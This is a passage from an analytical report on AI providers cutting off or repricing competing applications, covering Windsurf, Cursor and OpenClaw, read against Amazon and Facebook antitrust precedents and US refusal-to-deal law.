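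The evidence on harm is mixed as well. *Amazon Entry on Amazon Marketplace*, a study of home and kitchen products in Germany from 2016 to 2021, found modest benefits for consumers and independent sellers when Amazon began selling. Fewer new products appeared after Amazon entered, but the same happened after a large independent seller entered.

The European Commission was more worried about the data. In 2020 it told Amazon of its preliminary view that Amazon's retail business was using non-public information about independent sellers, such as their orders and revenues, to decide what to sell and at what price. Amazon disagreed, but settled in December 2022 by making commitments that bind it legally. It promised

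- not to use non-public data on independent sellers in its competing retail business, whether through software or through employees;
- to treat all sellers equally when choosing the featured offer, the one that a shopper gets by clicking the main purchase button, and to show a second offer when its price or delivery differs enough;
- to set non-discriminatory conditions for Prime, its fast-delivery programme, and let sellers in it choose their own carriers.

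The commitments on Prime and the second offer last seven years, and the others last five. An independent trustee monitors compliance. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine, so no court tested the Commission's evidence.

An AI provider is in much the same position as Amazon before 2022, because it knows from its billing which customers are growing fast. Many providers promise business customers not to train models on their data, but that promise doesn't necessarily stop a product team from looking at customers' token volumes before deciding what to build.

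The FTC's case against Amazon is still open. The FTC mainly accuses Amazon of punishing sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere and of pressing them to use its delivery services. It also accuses Amazon of placing its own products above ones it knows to be better. In 2024 Judge John Chun of the federal court in Seattle let most of the case go ahead, and he later set a trial without a jury for February 2027. Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2025 resolved a separate case about how it signed people up for Prime.

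### Facebook's rule against copying

Facebook is the closest precedent for a provider that applies its usage rules in its own favour. The dispute concerned a written policy, and emails survive from the people who applied it.

Facebook opened its platform to outside developers in 2007. If a user agreed, an app could use Facebook's APIs to read information such as the user's list of friends. This was especially useful to new social apps, which are of little use until a user's friends join. Facebook benefited too, because the apps gave people more reasons to use it. But it later forbade developers to send user data to any product that "replicates a core Facebook product or service" without Facebook's permission.

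On January 24, 2013, Twitter launched Vine, a six-second video app that let new users find their Facebook friends. The same day Justin Osofsky, a Facebook executive, emailed colleagues that the company would shut off Vine's access to friend data unless anyone objected, and that it had a response ready for the press. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, replied, "Yup, go for it." The next day Osofsky publicly clarified the policy, writing that it affected a small number of apps that copied Facebook's functions, or used Facebook to grow without making it easy for people to share anything back.

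Calling six-second videos a core Facebook product is a stretch. Instagram, which Facebook had bought the year before, added video only five months later. Facebook may simply have been retaliating against Twitter, which in July 2012 had stopped Instagram's users from finding their Twitter friends. That would still be a decision about a competitor rather than the app's behaviour, but it makes the case a weaker example of a platform targeting a small developer. Facebook also cut off smaller companies in 2013, including the messaging apps Voxer and MessageMe.

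The emails became public through a lawsuit. Six4Three, the maker of an app that found users' friends' swimsuit photos, had sued Facebook in California over a later change to the platform and obtained internal documents, which the court sealed. In 2018 a British parliamentary committee investigating Facebook compelled Six4Three's founder to hand over the documents while he was visiting London, and it published a selection that December. They also showed that Facebook had let some companies, including Airbnb and Netflix, keep fuller access to friend data after restricting it for everyone else. Facebook withdrew the rule against copying the same week the documents were published. It called the rule out of date, and said that such restrictions were common in the industry and that Six4Three had picked documents that gave a one-sided account.

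### Refusing to deal under American law

In December 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, accusing it of protecting a monopoly in personal social networking through its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and its platform rules. Judge James Boasberg, of the federal court in Washington, dismissed the complaint in June 2021, partly because the FTC had barely supported its claim that Facebook had a monopoly. On the platform rules, he relied on two Supreme Court cases about when a monopolist must do business with a competitor.

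US antitrust law generally doesn't require a company to deal with its competitors, and *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) is the strongest statement of that rule. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local telephone companies to let competitors use parts of their networks. A customer of one competitor complained that Verizon was filling competitors' orders late or not at all. The Supreme Court held that this might violate the act but didn't violate antitrust law. It reasoned that companies may invest less if they have to share the results, that judges are poorly placed to set prices and terms, and that forcing competitors to negotiate may help them collude.

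*Aspen Skiing* (1985) is the main exception. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement, and then refused to sell the smaller company lift tickets even at the full retail price. The Court found this illegal, since the larger company seemed willing to lose money to hurt its competitor. *Trinko* later placed the case at or near the outer limit of the law. Lower courts have drawn three conditions from it, which Boasberg applied:

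1. The monopolist had previously dealt with the competitor voluntarily, and presumably at a profit.
2. It gave up short-term profit in order to harm competition.
3. It refused to sell the competitor something that it already sold to similarly situated customers.

Boasberg concluded that Facebook could lawfully have a general policy of denying API access to competitors. Such a policy covers many companies that Facebook had never dealt with, so the policy as a whole can't meet the first condition. Cutting off particular companies, possibly including Vine, might have been illegal. But those cut-offs all happened in 2013, seven years before the lawsuit, and the FTC had no power to seek an injunction over conduct that old.

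The FTC filed a new complaint, and in January 2022 Boasberg let the claims about Instagram and WhatsApp proceed but excluded those about the platform rules, which Facebook had dropped in 2018. After a trial in 2025, he ruled on November 18 for Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called. He found that Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube, and that the FTC hadn't proved that it has a monopoly today. So no court has decided whether cutting off Vine was illegal.

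An AI provider that stopped serving a paying customer would fit the Aspen conditions better than Facebook did in most of its refusals. The customer would have a record of voluntary and profitable dealing, and the provider would still be selling the same model to others at a published price. But it would be hard to show that the provider sacrificed profit if its servers were full, since it would then lose no money by cutting the customer off. The customer would also first have to prove a monopoly, which looks difficult in a market with at least three strong suppliers.

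American law is also much more forgiving of bad terms than EU law. The complaint in *Trinko* was partly about slow service, and the Court analysed it as a refusal to supply. In *linkLine* (2009), it held that a company with no antitrust duty to supply a competitor isn't liable for a margin squeeze, as long as its retail price isn't illegally low. The EU treats a margin squeeze as an abuse in its own right. A developer whom a provider throttles or squeezes would probably have a weak case in the United States, even against a monopolist, and a reasonable one in Europe if it could show that the provider was dominant.

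### Evidence that outsiders could get

The cases against Google and Amazon rest largely on rankings, which anyone can see by running a search. The Commission's evidence against Google included about 1.7 billion queries, but 184 volunteers with a browser extension were enough to reveal a pattern at Amazon. AI providers have no public equivalent of these rankings. A developer can measure an API's response times, failure rates and changes in limits, but it can't see what service its competitors get.

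Outsiders can still test for some of this. Several developers could pool their logs and use Waldfogel's method to look for a sudden change around the date the provider launches a competing product. Many coding agents run on the user's own computer and call the model over the internet, so an outsider can compare how quickly the model responds to the provider's own agent and to a third-party one. Published token and subscription prices allow a rough check for a margin squeeze, and the dates when each customer gets a new model are often public. These checks would not reveal a private discount or prove that slower replies were deliberate.

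The case against Facebook depended on the company's emails. Without them, Vine's loss of access would have looked like one more cut-off under a rule that Facebook said it applied to everyone. AI companies have similar emails and chat messages, and lawsuits such as Elon Musk's against OpenAI have made some of them public. But a small developer can rarely afford to sue its main supplier, and the Facebook emails took almost six years to become public, by which time it was too late to act on them in court.

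Competition authorities can get such documents sooner. The FTC can demand them without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their investments and partnerships in AI.

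## Windsurf and Cursor: access withdrawn after a rival's purchase

Outsiders can sometimes learn why an AI provider dropped a customer even when there is no lawsuit, because the people involved explain the decision publicly. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of its direct supply of Claude from Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought. SpaceX owns xAI, the lab that makes the Grok models. Executives on all sides commented on both decisions within days.

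### Windsurf loses Claude

Windsurf sells an editor in which an AI model writes and changes code. Like Cursor, it lets users choose among models from several labs. By April 2025 its annual revenue had reached $100 million, and that spring Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was negotiating to buy the company for about $3 billion.

Windsurf's access problems began in late May, when Anthropic released Claude 4. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) reports that Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Cognition's coding agent Devin could offer the new models directly at launch, but Windsurf could not. Its users could reach Claude 4 only by opening their own Anthropic accounts and entering a personal API key, which cost them more and was less convenient.

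On June 3 Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, announced on X that Anthropic was also ending nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the older Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf's Access to Claude Models* (Blumberg, 2025) reports that Windsurf had under five days' notice. Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now on the site of its later owner, Cognition, says the company had been willing to pay for the capacity throughout. Windsurf found some Claude capacity at other companies that host the models, but not enough for all its users. It stopped offering the Claude 3 models to free and trial users unless they brought their own keys, and cut its rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to make that model more attractive. Paying customers kept the older models, with a warning about possible interruptions.

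Anthropic quickly gave its reasons. Steve Mnich, a spokesman, said the company was concentrating on lasting partnerships. Two days after Mohan's post, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief scientist, told a conference that computing capacity was short, but he put more weight on the reported purchase. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes him as saying that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

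Anthropic also had a conflict of interest before it made the decision, because Windsurf competed with Claude Code, which Anthropic had launched in February. But Cursor, Copilot and Devin competed with Claude Code too, and they kept their access to Claude. If Anthropic had wanted to weaken Claude Code's competitors, Cursor would have been a more obvious target, because it was larger. The reported sale to OpenAI is the clearest difference between Windsurf and the others.

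The shortage of capacity was probably real, but it explains only why some customer had to get less. It also meant that Anthropic would lose little revenue by dropping one, since other customers would use the capacity. Anthropic seems to have chosen Windsurf because OpenAI might buy it.

OpenAI's period of exclusive negotiation ended on July 11 without a deal to buy Windsurf, according to Garfinkle's *OpenAI's $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses* (2025). Google hired Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of staff, and licensed Windsurf's technology. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) reports that Google took no stake in the company. Most of the 250 employees stayed at Windsurf. On July 14 Cognition announced that it would buy what remained of the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup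 Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025).

By July 16, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, which Windsurf had never been able to offer before. VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin* includes the phrase "friends with Anthropic again" in its headline.

This comes close to a natural experiment. Windsurf competed with Claude Code in both June and July, and by July its new owner had another product that did too. Yet access returned within five days of the collapse of OpenAI's bid. The comparison isn't perfect, because by then Windsurf had lost its founders and was a weaker competitor, and Anthropic may have had more computing capacity. Still, together with Kaplan's remark, it is good evidence that Anthropic withdrew access because OpenAI was going to own Windsurf.

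Anthropic also acted before the purchase was complete. Techzine and Blumberg both wrote as if OpenAI had already bought Windsurf, but Windsurf was still an independent company. It lost a major supplier because of a planned purchase that fell through five weeks later.

### Clauses against competing products

Another problem with Kaplan's remark is that Anthropic apparently was selling Claude to OpenAI at the time. OpenAI's engineers had ordinary developer access to the models until August 1, 2025, when Anthropic revoked it shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5. Anthropic may not have looked closely at the account before then, and a few engineers use much less capacity than a popular editor. But Anthropic restricted Windsurf, which OpenAI hoped to buy, two months before it restricted OpenAI itself.

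This time Anthropic relied on its commercial terms, which prohibit customers from reverse engineering its models or using them to develop competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Wired reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and that its technical staff had used Claude Code in the run-up to GPT-5. Christopher Nulty, an Anthropic spokesman, called this a direct violation of the terms. OpenAI replied that it was doing industry-standard benchmarking and safety work, according to Crouse (2025) in *Claude API Controversy*. Anthropic told Wired it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Both companies therefore accepted such tests as legitimate, but they disagreed about whether OpenAI's engineers had gone beyond them. Outsiders can't settle that without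 seeing the usage logs.

Anthropic's ban on developing competing products is broad if taken literally. Cursor, Devin and Windsurf all use Claude to run products that compete with Claude Code, yet Anthropic sells to them and recommends some of them as partners to its users' employers. In practice, Anthropic can use the clause to refuse some competitors and ignore it with others. Facebook's rule against apps that replicated its core functions worked similarly.

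OpenAI's business terms in 2025 were narrower, barring customers from using the models' outputs to develop competing AI models. A coding assistant could show GPT's answers to its users under that rule, but a lab could not train a competing model on them. Customers could therefore tell in advance whether a use would breach the terms, which left OpenAI less room to decide case by case.

Anthropic made the same distinction in January 2026, when it continued to supply Cursor, a rival application, but blocked xAI engineers from using Claude there because they worked for a rival lab. In a memo obtained by the press, xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was applying a new policy to all its major competitors. The memo is second-hand evidence of a general policy.

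### Why distillation worries a supplier

A lab can distil a competitor's model using only prompts and the model's answers, without its training data or its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Coding tools produce especially good material for this because each job can leave a record of what the user asked for, which files the model opened, what it changed and whether the tests passed. A lab can then keep only the records of successful jobs.

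Price is hardly an obstacle, since a hundred thousand of the six-dollar agent jobs described earlier would cost $600,000 before input charges. A lab could buy them through an ordinary account, but OpenAI might notice a single account sending unusual prompts in bulk. A lab that owned a popular coding tool would avoid this problem, because the tool's customers would supply realistic tasks and pay for the answers, and the traffic would look normal to OpenAI.

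OpenAI could not see what the tool's owner did with the records afterwards. The supplier therefore has to rely on the owner's promises, on technical limits that the owner accepts, or on an audit. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, makes a similar argument about the volume and quality of Cursor's outputs. IDC also points out that nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

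### OpenAI gives notice to Cursor

SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026. In June it agreed to buy Anysphere, the start-up that makes Cursor, for $60 billion in shares. In July, Cursor and SpaceX's AI business jointly released the model Grok 4.5, which Cursor offered on every plan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). The purchase closed on August 14.

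On August 28 OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor, and proposed November 12 as the last day. It explained the decision the same day in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. Its contract with Cursor contained a change-of-control clause, which lets one party end a contract after the other gets a new owner. OpenAI didn't have to show that Cursor had broken any rule, but it had only a limited time to cancel. It gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, and said it wouldn't provide future models to Cursor in the meantime.

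The deadline partly explains why OpenAI acted before SpaceX had done anything with its models. If OpenAI had waited to see how the new owner behaved, it would have lost this way out of the contract. The deadline also gave OpenAI a strong bargaining position, since SpaceX had just paid $60 billion for a product whose appeal depended partly on the choice of models it offered.

OpenAI's stated reason was that it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, given its experience with Elon Musk's companies. It cited two earlier breaches. In one, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company. OpenAI linked to a 2023 New York Times article reporting that Musk had cut off OpenAI's paid access to Twitter's data. If this is the breach OpenAI meant, its complaint was that a supplier had cut it off. That gives OpenAI a reason to doubt Musk's reliability, but it is little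 evidence of how SpaceX would use OpenAI's models.

The other breach is much more relevant. In the spring of 2026, during the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms by training Grok on outputs from OpenAI's models. OpenAI said that xAI's own terms contain similar restrictions. If a company has distilled a supplier's models once and then buys a tool that produces a large stream of that supplier's outputs, the supplier has a good reason to ask for guarantees. It has a weaker reason to refuse supply altogether, unless no guarantee would be good enough.

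OpenAI's last argument was about safety. It wrote that advancing capabilities gave it new responsibility for how customers used its upcoming model, Astra, and that it normally relies on custom contracts to make large integrations safe. A provider has a clear reason to withhold a powerful model from a partner it can't trust with it, but this argument mostly applies to Astra and doesn't explain why Cursor should also lose the older models it had offered for years.

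Musk responded, "I couldn't care less." Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor who had become a SpaceX executive, said that the companies were talking. He also said that Cursor had treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure for years, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*. Cursor had little legal protection in Europe, where the rules on switching between cloud services help only customers who want to leave a provider.

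### What a personal API key preserves

If OpenAI had gone ahead, developers could still have used its existing models in Cursor by entering their own API keys and paying OpenAI's standard prices. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) warns that a personal key can't reproduce the features that depend on Cursor's own access to a model. According to IDC, the losses would have included Cursor's managed model selection, billing and request routing. A developer would have had to manage a second account and bill, and a large company would have had to do so for all its programmers.

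Personal keys would have given OpenAI a direct contract with each developer. IDC thinks this could make misuse easier to trace and the terms easier to enforce. But it would not have fully protected OpenAI against distillation, because OpenAI's answers would still have appeared inside an editor that SpaceX owned.

Personal keys also reduce the revenue a provider loses when it cuts off a rival. In the earlier example, a complete cut-off was profitable only if more than half of the rival's users moved to the provider's own application. If half of the users stay with the rival and bring the provider the same margin through their own keys, the threshold falls to a quarter. Allowing personal keys is considerate to developers, but it also protects the provider's revenue.

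### The cut-off that never took effect

Cursor kept its access to OpenAI's models, although August coverage, such as Moon's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), reported that it would lose them on November 12. OpenAI extended the deadline when that day came, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which renamed Cursor Grok Build that week. Grok Build offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) confirms the reversal.

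OpenAI may still have acted on its refusal to supply new models. The December agreement brought Astra to Cursor, so Cursor's users probably had no direct access to it during the autumn. A delay of a few months matters in this market, as Cursor showed when it got a Claude model before GitHub Copilot did.

OpenAI said that the new agreement strengthens protections around how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both teams made this possible. The companies haven't published the terms. If the protections are serious, OpenAI kept to its original reason, since it lacked confidence in August and resumed normal supply after obtaining safeguards. But then safeguards could have solved the problem from the beginning, and OpenAI threatened the cut-off mainly to get them. The sequence of events also fits the possibility that OpenAI mainly wanted better commercial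 terms and that the protections are minor.

### How much Codex explains

OpenAI had a clear stake in the decision because its coding agent, Codex, competes directly with Cursor. IDC argues that removing OpenAI's models from Cursor would strengthen Codex by making it the main place to use those models with software designed for them. IDC says this helps explain why OpenAI was willing to give up the revenue from Cursor.

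IDC doesn't estimate how many developers would have moved, but there is reason to expect a modest number, since Cursor's users could have switched to Claude or Grok without leaving the editor, or kept OpenAI's older models through their own keys. Even a quarter, the threshold in the example above, looks hard to reach. Withholding Astra would have helped Codex more, because developers who wanted OpenAI's newest model would have had fewer places to get it.

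The timing also counts against the idea that OpenAI acted mainly to help Codex. OpenAI supplied Cursor for nearly four years, including after Codex became a competitor, and gave notice two weeks after SpaceX took over Cursor. If Cursor had stayed independent, OpenAI would probably still have been supplying it that autumn. The benefit to Codex could still have made it easier for OpenAI to accept losing a large customer.

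The closest comparison is Microsoft, which owns GitHub Copilot and trains its own models, and which OpenAI still supplies. Owning both a coding tool and a lab is evidently not enough to lose access to OpenAI's models. But unlike SpaceX, Microsoft hasn't admitted to distilling OpenAI's models, which would justify treating the two companies differently. Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI, unlike SpaceX, and that stake might bias OpenAI's decision.

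The feud between Musk and Sam Altman could also explain the cutoff. Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Musk had sued OpenAI and Altman for $150 billion, and lost in May when a jury found that he had filed too late. A grudge is hard to separate from reasonable distrust here, since both come from the same history, but either way the reason for the cutoff is Cursor's new owner.

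### Anthropic's opposite choice

In August 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether to keep supplying Claude to Cursor, as it had with Windsurf a year earlier. A rival lab's parent company now owned Cursor, which ran on Claude and competed with Claude Code. Unlike the Windsurf purchase, this one was complete, and Anthropic had already stopped xAI's engineers from using Claude in Cursor that January. Yet hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to add computing capacity to support Claude in Cursor.

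One possible reason, according to IDC, is that Anthropic gets computing power from SpaceX, which could outweigh its concerns about competition from Cursor and Grok. Anthropic needs a great deal of computing power, and SpaceX might be less generous if Anthropic offended it. The contrast between the two cases makes this explanation plausible, but IDC has no internal documents or statements from Anthropic to support it.

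Other explanations also fit. Cursor was a much larger customer than Windsurf had been, so dropping it would have cost Anthropic more revenue. OpenAI's planned departure gave Anthropic a chance to win a larger share of Cursor's traffic, which made staying more profitable than it would have been a day earlier. Anthropic may also see xAI as a less dangerous rival than OpenAI. Anthropic also had more capacity to sell in 2026 than it did when Kaplan complained of a shortage.

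None of these explanations fits well with Kaplan's principle that it is odd to sell Claude to a direct competitor. Anthropic applied that principle to Windsurf, which a competitor only hoped to buy, but not to Cursor, which a competitor owned. If the SpaceX contract did make the difference, Anthropic's decision about access depended on a business relationship unrelated to how Cursor used Claude. That would be bias in favour of a customer, arising from Anthropic's stake in a contract for computing power. Checking only providers' own applications for bias would miss it.

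### Refusing an owner and refusing an application

A provider has reasons to refuse an application owned by a rival lab that don't apply to an independent developer's. It may be protecting its models rather than its own application, because the lab could distil them or learn from usage data where they are weak. The provider might also reasonably hesitate to build its business around a customer that plans to replace it.

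But these reasons support different measures. The risk of distillation supports limits on storing and reusing outputs, with some way to check compliance, and OpenAI says its December agreement includes protections of this general kind. The risk supports refusing access completely only when the provider can't trust the new owner to honour the limits. Anthropic didn't publicly offer Windsurf any such arrangement in 2025, and gave it less than a week to adjust. The change-of-control clause in OpenAI's contract was fairer to the customer, because it tied the right to cancel to a completed purchase and set a notice period in advance.

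Whether Anthropic objected to Windsurf or to OpenAI matters much less for users and for competition. In either case, Windsurf's free users lost Claude and Claude Code had a weaker rival. American refusal-to-deal law would probably have given Windsurf little help under either explanation, and the episode later prompted proposals for neutrality rules.

When labs withhold models from applications because of who owns them, they also affect who buys applications. A coding tool that offers every lab's models is worth less to a lab that expects the others to withdraw theirs, which could help tools stay independent. But if the lab buys the tool anyway, users are more likely to end up with an application tied to a single family of models. IDC expects the market to move towards such pairs of models and harnesses.

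Application companies are also becoming harder to distinguish from labs. Cursor was training its own models on top of a Chinese open model, and it built Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI business before the takeover closed. A provider could have found grounds to refuse Cursor access as a rival lab while Cursor was still independent.

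## OpenClaw: one price for the provider's own tools and another for outsiders

In April 2026, Anthropic began charging Claude subscribers by the token when they used Claude through OpenClaw, instead of including that use in their subscription. OpenClaw's users never lost access to Claude, and Anthropic did not change the price of its own competing tools. Outsiders can study this decision more easily than the Windsurf and Cursor ones because Anthropic publishes its prices, so they can compare what the same customer pays for the same model in Anthropic's tool and in somebody else's.

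### A flat fee and a meter

Anthropic sells Claude by subscription and through an API. In spring 2026, subscribers paid a fixed monthly fee of $20 for the Pro plan and $100 or $200 for the two sizes of Max. The fee covers Claude's apps and Claude Code up to limits that reset every five hours and every week. API customers pay for each token. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, gives API prices for Claude Opus 4.7 of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

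OpenClaw is a free, open-source harness that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It remembers earlier conversations, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and can work all day unsupervised. Users could connect it to a Claude subscription with an OAuth token, a credential that lets software act for a signed-in person. OpenClaw's requests then counted against the plan's limits, just as Claude Code's did. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 135,000 copies were running by early April.

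Estimates of the discount vary a lot, partly because it depends on how much of the allowance a person uses. The Next Web reports that heavy agent users paid less than a fifth of the API price for their tokens, and TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (2026) puts the share at about a tenth. Digital Applied cites an estimate of a 15- to 30-fold discount from Zed, which makes a code editor. Somebody who pays $200 and uses $150 worth of tokens gets no discount. At the other end, Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* says that OpenClaw would cost $25 to $50 a day at metered rates, or roughly $750 to $1,500 a month.

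### Blocks, credits and reversals

Anthropic first acted against outside tools in January 2026, the same month it blocked xAI's engineers from using Claude in Cursor. AussieClaw's *So Your Claude OAuth Got Banned* (2026), a post on a small blog, dates the first checks on Anthropic's servers to January 9. ifeng's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists OpenClaw, OpenCode, Cline and RooCode among the outside tools that suddenly stopped working. In mid-February, Anthropic rewrote its terms to restrict subscription logins to Claude.ai and Claude Code.

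Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, announced the full rule on X late on a Friday and that it took effect the next day, April 4. Anthropic told subscribers by email that their plans would no longer cover third-party harnesses, starting with OpenClaw, according to a copy that a user called firloop posted in the Hacker News thread *Tell HN*. Users could keep their Claude login but would pay separately for "extra usage". Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's fee, discounts of up to 30% on prepaid usage, and a refund if they wanted to leave.

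Within weeks there was a way around the rule. Claude Code has a command, `claude -p`, that other programs can run to carry out one instruction without a person typing. A commenter on *Anthropic says OpenClaw-style Claude CLI usage is allowed again* (jmsflknr, 2026) explained that a harness could not use the login to send its own requests, but it could run its tasks inside Claude Code. Steinberger, posting as steipete, wrote that Cherny had publicly approved this and that he had turned off features that used too many tokens. Yet he said Anthropic still blocked parts of OpenClaw's system prompt, the standing instructions that a harness sends to the model. Steinberger worked for OpenAI by then, so he wasn't a neutral witness. But if he was right, Anthropic was singling out OpenClaw even when it used Anthropic's own software.

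In mid-May Anthropic announced that from June 15 subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside harnesses. Zed told its users that the credit would be $20 on Pro and $100 or $200 on Max, matching the plan's fee. Users would spend it at API prices. The credit would also have to cover `claude -p` and the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. According to The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*, Anthropic described the change as a division between interactive and programmatic use.

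That is a more neutral principle than asking who made the tool, but Anthropic didn't apply it consistently. By Zed's account, using Claude Code through Zed's editor would have drawn on the credit even when a person typed every request by hand, while typing the same requests into Anthropic's own window would have drawn on the plan.

Anthropic then paused the change on the day it was due to begin, two hours after announcing that it had started, according to ifeng.

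### The present terms

The pause didn't restore the terms in place before April. In a notice in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, Anthropic told users that the Agent SDK, `claude -p` and third-party apps would still draw on plan limits. But Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), a blog post from July, reproduces a warning in the outside harness Pi that Anthropic bills Pi's use by the token. This is probably because the notice covered only tools that work through Anthropic's software, while Pi used the login directly.

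In October Anthropic added monthly API credits, which customers can spend with an API key without affecting their plan limits. According to Anthropic's price list, the credits are $100 a month with Max and $200 with Ultra, the current name of the larger plan. At the Forrester analyst's rate, $200 would run OpenClaw for four to eight days.

| How a customer runs Claude | What pays for it |
|---|---|
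| Typing in Claude's apps or Claude Code | Plan limits |
| `claude -p` or the Agent SDK, signed in with a plan | Plan limits |
| OpenClaw, running `claude -p` on the user's computer | Plan limits (as of July) |
| An outside harness that uses the plan login directly | Paid credits, if Anthropic allows the tool |
| An outside harness with an API key | API prices, after any monthly credit |

Anthropic keeps a lot of discretion over whether subscribers can use their plans in outside tools. Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account* says the company may let subscribers use certain third-party tools and may charge that use to paid credits. Its *Legal and compliance* bars developers from offering a Claude login in their own apps or routing their users' requests through plans, and says Anthropic may enforce this without notice. A developer therefore can't know in advance whether customers will be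 able to use their plans. TMTPost's *Claude关联计费测试上线，第三方应用AI消费能“按需结算”* reports that in November Anthropic began testing Linked Billing, which lets people pay for an outside app's Claude use from their own account. They no longer have to hand over an API key, but they still pay for what the app uses.

OpenAI has been more open than Anthropic. It let subscribers use their plans in third-party agents when Anthropic stopped allowing this in February, and in June OpenClaw's documentation page *Anthropic* still listed OpenAI Codex subscriptions as a way to pay. OpenAI competes with outside harnesses through Codex just as Anthropic does through Claude Code, so owning a harness doesn't force a provider to close its plans. But OpenAI also had more to gain from openness because it was trying to win coding customers from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*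 reports that Sam Altman offered new business customers two months of free Codex after the May announcement.

Google may have been stricter than either. In *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complained that the company had permanently closed paid accounts on Antigravity, its coding tool, without warning. The post gives one side of a dispute and doesn't establish Google's policy.

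### What prompt caching can explain

Anthropic's official reason for the April rule was that outside harnesses put "an outsized strain" on its systems. Cherny gave a more technical explanation, prompt caching.

A model keeps no memory between requests. At the fortieth step of a job, the harness has to resend the instructions, the files and the results of the previous 39 steps, most of which the model has just processed. With prompt caching, the provider stores the results of that processing and reuses them, which is much cheaper than starting over. Only the part of the prompt before the first change can be reused. If a harness puts the current time in the first line of the prompt, almost nothing can come from the cache.

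Cached results also expire, after five minutes by default in OpenClaw's settings. Claude Code gets many cache hits during a busy coding session, but an assistant that checks for new messages every half hour would usually run after the cache has expired.

Suppose a job uses 100 million input tokens at $5 per million, and cached tokens cost a tenth of that. (This ignores the surcharge for storing text in the cache.)

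- With 90% cache hits, the cost is 90 × $0.50 + 10 × $5 = $95.
- With 50% cache hits, the cost is 50 × $0.50 + 50 × $5 = $275.

So the less efficient harness costs 2.9 times as much for the same work. Output tokens lower that ratio, because caching doesn't make them cheaper. If both harnesses also generate two million output tokens at $25 per million, the totals are $145 and $325, a ratio of 2.2.

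Better caching could explain a factor of two or three, but the estimated discounts range from a factor of five to 30. Counting only input, a customer whose OpenClaw bill is $1,500 a month with a 50% cache hit rate would pay about $518 at a 90% rate, still more than two and a half times the $200 fee. If the harness already caches well, better caching can't explain any of the gap.

API customers already pay for their own cache misses, and Anthropic could apply the same rule to subscriptions by counting an uncached token as ten cached ones. A wasteful harness would then use up its allowance sooner, at no extra cost to Anthropic. Poor caching is therefore a good reason to give OpenClaw users less work for their $200, but not to exclude efficient harnesses. Anthropic could also help fix the waste, and Cherny said he had submitted changes to OpenClaw's code to improve its caching. Some of the waste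 may have come from logging in with a subscription, since a February version of OpenClaw's documentation page *Anthropic (Claude)* warned that cache settings didn't work with subscriptions.

Constant use is a better explanation. Flat plans are affordable because most people don't use their full allowance. One commenter in firloop's thread guessed that a typical subscriber uses about 15% of it. If so, a program that runs until it reaches the limit costs nearly seven times as much to serve as a typical subscriber. Anthropic was short of capacity and had recently tightened the five-hour limits for its own users during business hours.

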